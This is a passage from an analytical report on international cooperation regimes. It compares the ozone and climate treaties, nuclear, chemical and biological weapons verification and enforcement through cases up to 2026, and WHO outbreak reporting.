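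Cheap substitutes are a stronger rival explanation. DuPont and others looked for alternatives in the 1970s, largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 as negotiations resumed. In 1987 there was still no commercial replacement for the CFCs in many refrigerators and foams. Electronics firms, which cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, later found that water-based cleaning or no cleaning worked well and often cost less. The regime thus helped produce cheap substitutes by making clear that there would be a market for them, but it could not have done so if none had been chemically possible at a tolerable price.

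American leadership mattered too, and the reason is visible in the cost estimates of the time.

| | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting CFCs alone | $21 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Cutting CFCs under the Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| Cutting greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion |

The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and mostly reflect deaths from skin cancer over many decades. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, and a higher estimate of climate damage would change them a lot. But the contrast is too large for assumptions alone to explain. On the agency's figures, the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, gained about 65 times its costs by acting alone. It therefore had no reason to wait for other countries, and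 the problem was hardly malign for it.

Barrett argues that nearly every other country followed the United States because the trade measures changed the incentives of outsiders. As in the model with ten states, each country that joined reduced the market open to the rest. The threat to restrict trade was believable because carrying it out also benefited members, by stopping CFC production from moving abroad and protecting their own manufacturers. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992 and is the usual example of a country that did so because of the trade measures.

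Barrett's argument is convincing, but the evidence is indirect. Members hardly ever had to restrict trade, which would be true whether the threat of restrictions worked or was never needed. The threat also can't fully explain participation, because China and India had large home markets and held out for the fund. It seems most likely that American interests and the prospect of substitutes made a treaty possible, and that the trade measures and the fund made it universal. Adjustments then allowed governments to act on new science within a few years. The case gives some support to Young's claim that design matters more than malignancy, but only because the leading states were willing to accept a strong design.

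### The Convention, Kyoto and Paris

Climate negotiators had better-organized science from the beginning than ozone negotiators did. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The scientists who write its reports are mostly unpaid, and they assess published research rather than doing new research for the panel. Governments then approve each report's summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to reject the findings later.

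Those findings became firmer. In 1990 the IPCC thought the observed warming could be natural. By 1995 it saw a "discernible human influence", in 2007 it considered human activity very likely to be the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Over the same three decades, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 60%.

States had meanwhile agreed on three treaties. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no binding limits. Its parties have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they make these by consensus.

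The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut their 2008–2012 emissions to an average of at least 5% below 1990 levels. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus another 30% in the next period. The penalty was weak because a country could avoid it by leaving, as Canada did when it was far above its target. President Clinton signed the protocol, but it faced opposition in the Senate and his successor rejected it, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* recounts. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries.

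The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that countries with Kyoto targets emitted about 7% less than they otherwise would have. But their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods, did not fall, because they imported more from countries without targets. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures guarded against this kind of shift. Similar measures would be much harder to design for the climate, since almost every product takes energy to make and fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. This may be one reason Young thinks some of the ozone regime's most notable features would not work for climate change.

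The goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years. Countries are legally required to submit targets and report on them, but not to meet them. Nearly every state could join because the agreement required so little of each, as Barrett's model would predict.

### American withdrawal and the failure in Antalya

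The United States left the Paris Agreement under President Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It is also leaving the Convention, which the Senate ratified unanimously. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' depositary notice, *United States of America* (2026). AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that the administration is also withdrawing from the IPCC and the Green Climate Fund, which helps poor countries. These withdrawals will remove the country responsible for nearly a quarter of historical carbon dioxide emissions from the regime's treaties, science panel and main fund.

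The remaining parties also failed to agree among themselves at COP31, the 2026 climate conference in Antalya. They negotiated for almost 50 hours past the deadline but adopted no overall decision, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). They disagreed mainly about whether to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The last draft left fossil fuels out, and the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected.

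Pushers, the states that want more, rejected this text. Under consensus, they can refuse a weak text just as laggards can refuse a strong one. They may have judged that no statement was better than one that quietly dropped an earlier promise. On the separate programme for cutting emissions, the objections came from laggards. Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed the draft decision, according to an Indian think tank cited in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

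The conference still produced agreements on carbon markets, finance and a fund for adapting to climate change, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Most of these keep the regime running, but none resolves the dispute over fossil fuels.

### Did Paris lower projected warming?

UNEP reports each year on the gap between what states promise or do and what their goals require. The 2026 edition puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference too small to show whether emissions have peaked. To keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible, emissions would have to fall by 45% from 2025 to 2035. Current pledges add up to a fall of 11 to 15%, between a quarter and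 a third of what is needed.

| UNEP report | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Warming by 2100 if states meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

When states adopted the Paris Agreement, warming projections were around 3 to 3.5°C. UNEP claims the agreement played a key role in lowering them, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

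UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement in projected warming to changes in method, and expects the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. The projection based on pledges then got worse in 2026. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, says this was due to the American withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions.

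Technology is the main rival explanation for the rest. According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster since Paris than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Solar panels were already getting cheaper well before 2015 because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, and much of this would probably have continued without Paris. The summary also cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments might have adopted many of those policies without the agreement.

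The best argument for the Paris Agreement is its role in the spread of net-zero targets. In 2015 the Paris conference asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. The report, published in 2018, found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to hold warming to that level. Britain, the European Union and many others then adopted net-zero targets. This probably would not have happened in the same way without the agreement. So far, though, the agreement has mostly affected promises. If states met all of their pledges and net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C, compared with 2.8°C under their current policies.

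An agreement's score under the Oslo-Potsdam formula depends heavily on what would have happened without it. Suppose the optimum is 1.5°C of warming and the result is 2.8°C. The Paris Agreement scores 0.35 if warming would otherwise have been 3.5°C, 0.13 if it would have been 3°C, and zero if better technology alone would have led to 2.8°C. Paris probably did lower projected warming, but nobody can say with confidence by how much, and the evidence is too weak to support UNEP's phrase "key role".

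The American withdrawals don't provide a clean test either. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, but NDTV's report links this to electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. The government that left the agreement was also relaxing climate policies at home, so one can't separate the effect of leaving from that of the politics behind it.

### What knowledge could and couldn't do

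In the statistical studies, nearly every route to success included good knowledge of the problem. The ozone regime fits that pattern only over its whole history. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while estimates of ozone loss were still changing and scientists had not agreed on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and then tightened it as the evidence came in. They could act before they had good knowledge because the first step was affordable and the treaty let them strengthen the controls quickly. An expensive or hard-to-reverse first step would have been much harder to justify on the evidence available then.

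Governments have known what causes climate change for decades. After COP31, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said there was "no ambiguity in the science", as allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Pact* reports. He is right about the basic causes, although much remains uncertain about tipping points and local damage. But an oil exporter can accept every IPCC finding and still lose money when the world stops buying oil. Better knowledge may even harden its position by showing more clearly what it would have to give up.

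Governments can also withhold support from the experts. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) says an important IPCC meeting in October 2026 ended in "profound disappointment". The timing of the panel's next report is uncertain, and National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* says this could complicate the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. A late report would matter less if ignorance were still the main obstacle to cutting emissions, because governments would then be waiting for it.

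## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons compared

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can all kill on a huge scale, but the bodies that deal with them have very different authority. Inspectors have a legal right to enter nuclear and chemical plants in most of the world, while nobody has a comparable right to check a laboratory for biological weapons.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
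|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| What it bans | Acquiring the weapons, for all members but five | Having or using the weapons | Developing, making or keeping the weapons |
| Who inspects | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | No standing body |
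| Who can act against a violator | UN Security Council | OPCW members, by suspending its rights, and the Security Council | UN Security Council |

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing dual-use technologies* that inspections have been vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies and that the lack of them has undermined the biological treaty. But states chose how much inspection to accept, and they may have agreed to more inspection where they had less to lose.

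### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an international agency with more authority than any that states have created since. It would have owned or managed the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The plan's American designers thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. If the agency alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

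The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while its rival was still armed. Soviet diplomats wanted to ban and destroy all bombs first, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

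*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any plan that left him without a bomb, even one with a fairer order of steps.

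### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much less of the superpowers. It recognizes the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from more advanced countries. The five also promise in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

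The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally. Inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them, but the nuclear-armed members' promise to disarm has no deadline and nobody to enforce it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. That explains why the superpowers supported it, but not why more than 180 other states joined. Many of them probably wanted to go without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours did too. If so, their problem was less malign than the two polluters', because a state that trusted its neighbours had little to gain by cheating. Inspections could give states a reason to trust their neighbours.

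### How nuclear safeguards work

Verification means checking by agreed means whether a party is doing what it promised. The IAEA, founded in 1957 and now the model for proposals for an "IAEA for AI", verifies the treaty through a system called safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure. For each plant and period, they calculate

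material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb.

The missing 6 kg may be only a measurement error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 8 kg (1% of the plutonium the plant received), an agency that wants false alarms in no more than 5% of years can't raise the alarm until about 13 kg is missing. A state that took 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about one time in four. This is why inspectors also use seals and cameras, which can show that somebody moved material even when the loss is too small to measure.

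If inspectors find a problem they can't resolve, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-member board. Thirteen seats belong to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members are elected for two years. The board can find that a state has broken its obligations and refer it to the Security Council. The agency can't impose sanctions itself, so a state protected by a permanent member of the Council may face no penalty beyond the finding.

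### Iraq, the Additional Protocol and North Korea

Material accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing seriously wrong. Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at the time, partly in buildings on the same site that inspectors did not visit. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them far wider access. Governments that relied on the earlier, narrower inspections had learned almost nothing about the danger.

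The agency already had the power to request "special inspections" of undeclared sites, but it had hardly used it. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it also report on their uranium mines, research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust that may contain traces of enriched uranium.

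More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it or, like Iran in 2021, stop applying it.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples suggested several operations. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, partly on the basis of American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which only called on North Korea to cooperate.

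A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. It collapsed in 2002 over evidence of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had caught North Korea's false declaration within months, so the International Atomic Energy Agency had learned from Iraq. But China did not want to see North Korea collapse, and an attack could have started a war within artillery range of Seoul. Better detection was of limited use because no government was willing to impose a penalty large enough to change North Korea's mind.

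### Iran and the 2026 review conference

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities. The IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, which ordered it to stop certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying, according to Wasil and colleagues. Iran later began to break the limits.

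On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. A second war followed in late February 2026.

The Business Times reports in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the first attacks, but Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. This contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. If Iran enriched it further, it would have enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick of 25 kg each. The agency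 believes that more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium is still at one site, but it can't verify this. In November 2026 it told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

The board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely. Russia, China and Iran later told the board that inspections could fully resume only after the fighting ended and Iran received guarantees against further attacks, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. At the end of November Iran's nuclear chief was still rejecting the agency's demands, according to The Times of Israel's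 *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The dispute also contributed to the failure of the 2026 conference that reviewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks but could not agree on a final document, as had also happened at the previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft document no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

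Negotiators had already greatly weakened the draft by removing all expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, which limited their largest nuclear weapons, had expired in February. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites experts who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty survives with less legitimacy. That seems right, since its obligations don't depend on a final document. Inspectors' loss of access in Iran does more immediate damage, because they cannot account for material that could go into bombs.

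### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it bans the weapons for all members. They must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, as well as civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists. The first includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, while the third includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses to make plastics. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared plants to check that their work matches the declarations.

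Routine visits have the same weakness as the inspections in Iraq, so the convention provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state can cover equipment or restrict access to sensitive rooms, but must then offer another way to show that it is complying.

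No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The possibility of one may deter cheating, but governments may also avoid requesting one because they fear it would find nothing, reveal their intelligence sources or provoke a demand in return. It is therefore impossible to say how well the convention's strongest power works.

The destruction of declared stockpiles is much better documented. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes in total, more than nine-tenths of it Russian or American, and inspectors watched its destruction. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Some of the destruction would have happened anyway, since the US Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its old chemical weapons. But the convention let each side check that the other was destroying its weapons too.

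### What the OPCW could do about Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But the government of Bashar al-Assad kept some weapons and used poison gas again.

OPCW inspectors soon found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. Ten years later, the UN disarmament office told the Security Council that the inspectors still could not consider it "accurate and complete" (United Nations, *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*). Russia maintained at the same meeting that Syria had fulfilled its obligations.

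Russia had also used its veto in 2017 to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. The OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and in 2018 they assigned the organization's own staff to identify the attackers. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way. In 2023 they urged all states to prevent transfers to Syria of chemicals and equipment that it could use for weapons.

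These measures bypassed the Russian veto and produced an official record of who was responsible, but they did not make Assad reveal the rest of his weapons. Inspectors got much wider access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others. If all of these are genuine, Assad declared only about one site in five.

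In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Syria's new government added a production facility and two storage sites to the country's old declaration in June, and Syria regained its voting rights in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first verified destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

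The convention still did some good under Assad, because he could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes he had given up. The American threat and Russia's willingness to press its ally probably deserve most of the credit. Holding a powerful state to account is harder still. Britain accuses Russia of repeatedly violating the convention, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* opposed giving Russia a seat on the Executive Council. Keeping Russia off the council would limit its influence over the OPCW but would not open any Russian laboratory to inspectors.

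### A biological ban without inspectors

States banned biological weapons two decades before they agreed on the chemical convention, partly because they did not insist on verification. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought these weapons were unreliable in battle and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. The weapons could also give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten mass killing, so the United States had reason to want a ban even if it couldn't check whether others obeyed it. The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections, and negotiators did not think they would be reliable anyway. A laboratory can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons with much the same equipment, and a small sample can become a dangerous quantity within days or weeks.

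A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto. Members have used this procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't submit them, and no one has a mandate to verify the reports that are submitted.

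The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

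Inspections would not necessarily have exposed the programme earlier. When American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw equipment that was hard to justify for civilian work, although their hosts denied everything. This suggests that inspectors could have become suspicious of a programme this large. But the visitors already knew from Pasechnik where to go and what to look for. A small programme run by a few people in one laboratory would also have been much easier to hide.

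From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare important laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheats but could reveal companies' trade secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. A few weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive tests. The project may have been legal, but inspectors could easily have mistaken it for a weapons programme. Other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but the talks collapsed when the United States withdrew its support.

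Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on compliance, verification and other issues. The group decides by consensus and had not agreed on a set of measures by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump proposed a verification system based on artificial intelligence but did not explain how it would get the information it needed. The convention still has only a handful of permanent staff.

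### The transparency-security trade-off

Even a state that intends to honor an arms control agreement can have good reason to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but that the same information can help an enemy attack it. An inspector who counts a country's missiles, for example, also learns where they are. Sometimes one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow. The two sides may then keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

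A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose inspectors visit a share *t* of a state's military sites and catch any cheating there. Cheating saves the state 3, and the penalty if it is caught is 5. As in the earlier example of deterrence, inspections prevent cheating only if

5*t* > 3

so inspectors have to see more than 60% of the sites. But suppose that seeing every site would raise the chance of a successful attack by 50 percentage points, and that such an attack would cost the state 20. Inspections then cost it 10*t*. If the agreement is worth 4 to the state, it will let inspectors see at most 40% of its sites, and no agreement is possible.

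| | Share inspectors need to see | Share the state will allow | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | More than 60% | Up to 40% | No |
| The penalty is 10 | More than 30% | Up to 40% | Yes |
| Full inspection raises the chance of a successful attack by only 10 points | More than 60% | 100% | Yes |
| Inspectors notice only half of the cheating at sites they visit | More than 120% | Up to 40% | No |

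If the larger penalty is a military strike, though, the state has another reason to fear what inspectors might reveal.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of 1991 but went on obstructing inspectors, which made governments think it still had large stocks. American intelligence used the UN inspections to spy on the services that protected Saddam Hussein, and in 1998 the United States and Britain bombed many of those services' buildings. Saddam's fear of inspections was therefore justified. But he also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, so fear of an American attack may not fully explain the obstruction.

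### Does the trade-off explain the three regimes?

The Baruch Plan fits the theory well. Foreign officials would have learned where the Soviet Union's most important mines and factories were, while the United States still had atomic bombs it could use against them. But since Stalin probably wanted a bomb in any case, the plan's failure doesn't show that safer inspections would have led to a deal.

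The Non-Proliferation Treaty largely avoids the trade-off because states without nuclear weapons open mostly civilian plants to inspectors, while the five recognized nuclear powers don't have to open their arsenals. The superpowers accepted inspections of their own missiles only in later treaties, when each had nuclear submarines that could survive an attack even if the enemy knew where every land-based missile was. This matches the third row of the table. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended the treaty the next year. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. His complaint was almost exactly the theory's argument, though it was also a convenient excuse for putting pressure on the United States.

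Iran makes a similar argument, accusing Israel and the United States of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, the Business Times reports. The attacks twice followed IAEA findings, which gives other governments a reason to worry but doesn't show that inspections helped to choose the targets. Iran's main enrichment sites had become public before inspectors entered them, one through the opposition group and another through Western intelligence. Iran had also hidden nuclear work long before these wars. The attacks can explain why it now refuses access better than they can explain its original violations.

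Chemical inspections are less dangerous to the inspected state, since most take place in civilian factories whose locations are not secret. The right to cover equipment during a challenge inspection was meant to reduce the remaining risk. This is consistent with the theory, but the evidence would be stronger if states had used challenge inspections against a serious rival.

The trade-off explains only part of the problem with biological weapons. The United States did worry about revealing its defence research, but it also wanted to protect trade secrets that had little to do with a military attack, and it doubted that the inspections would work. If those doubts were right, the draft protocol resembled the last row of the table, where even complete access would not deter cheating. Inspectors would then need better ways to tell a weapons programme from ordinary research, as well as safer inspections.

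### Great-power interest, military usefulness and alliances

Realists would say that powerful states decide when these regimes work. Iran's case supports them, since the agency referred it to the Security Council twice under the same rules, with different results. In 2006 Russia and China allowed the Council to act, but in 2026 they opposed even the referral. The attacks on Iran make the comparison imperfect, but the agency's formal authority can't explain the difference. Great powers can also agree to keep weapons from others, as they largely did when they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their interests seem to matter most for enforcement, whereas the trade-off explains more about how much inspection states will accept.

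States may also give up weapons simply because they don't need them. This is a good explanation for the American decisions on chemical and biological weapons, both of which came before the relevant treaty. It would also explain why states accepted chemical inspections but have not given up their nuclear arsenals. Assad kept some chemical weapons because he still found them useful against rebels and civilians. But a weapon's usefulness depends partly on what rivals have, and a state will find it easier to give one up if it can see others doing the same. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, considered biological weapons useful enough to justify a vast secret programme.

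Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. This is partly because of American alliances. Countries such as West Germany and Japan had less need of a bomb because the United States promised to defend them. South Korea began a secret programme after the United States withdrew some of its troops in 1971, and largely gave it up under American pressure. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, but the threat of losing American support probably mattered more than the treaty.

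Alliances don't explain every case. Britain and France built bombs although they were American allies, while neutral Sweden gave up its programme and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) that members of the treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that states with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join. The adjustment can't fully capture governments' private intentions, but the result makes it harder to attribute nuclear restraint to alliances alone. A clearer test would come if several allies stopped trusting the American promise to defend them while the treaty and its inspections stayed the same.

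## Pandemics and the World Health Organization

A virus can reach dozens of countries in the months that weapons inspectors can spend on one suspicious site. If cases double every five days, an eight-day delay triples them, and a six-week delay multiplies them by more than 300. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, therefore has to warn governments while it still knows little about a disease. It gets much of its information from the country with the outbreak, whose government may have good reason to withhold it.

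### Why governments hide outbreaks

A government that reports an outbreak gives other countries time to prepare, but those countries may respond by cancelling flights and refusing its exports. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, describes a collective-action problem in which all states would be safer if everyone reported quickly, but they can't credibly promise not to overreact to the news. In both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that leaders impose barriers to avoid losing political support at home.

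Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, models the reporting decision. When foreign governments are sure that an outbreak is severe, they choose

help = (1 + α) / γ

restrictions = (1 − α) / λ

where α, between 0 and 1, is how closely the country's politics and economy are tied to theirs, and γ and λ are how costly help and restrictions are to them. Close ties bring more help and fewer restrictions, because foreign governments would share the losses. The country gains by reporting if the help is worth more than the restrictions cost. Suppose γ is 4 and λ is 2. A country with an α of 0.8 would get 0.45 in help and 0.1 in restrictions, so it reports. With an α of 0.2 it would get 0.3 in help and 0.4 in restrictions, so it conceals the outbreak.

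If WHO will publish the news anyway, a government that hides an outbreak still faces the restrictions and also loses some reputation, so both countries report. Ge finds that after WHO gained the power to publish, reporting rose among states isolated from the United States and its allies, but not among those isolated from China or Russia. However, she measures reporting by counting the notices WHO published, so part of the increase may come from WHO's greater freedom to publish.

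WHO opposes most barriers, arguing that they do little to stop a disease. Ge cites evidence that border restrictions can work early in an outbreak. If that is right, the problem is more malign than WHO's advice implies, because other states have a sound reason to impose the measures that discourage reporting.

Governments also can't report outbreaks they haven't detected. Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described shortages of staff and tests, as well as political and bureaucratic obstacles. *Concealing Disease*, which covers outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, finds evidence that governments' unwillingness to report also matters. More money for laboratories would therefore help, but it probably wouldn't be enough.

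### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations legally bind 196 states. Under the 1969 version, states often failed to report diseases and imposed excessive restrictions, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. WHO's members adopted the current version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007.

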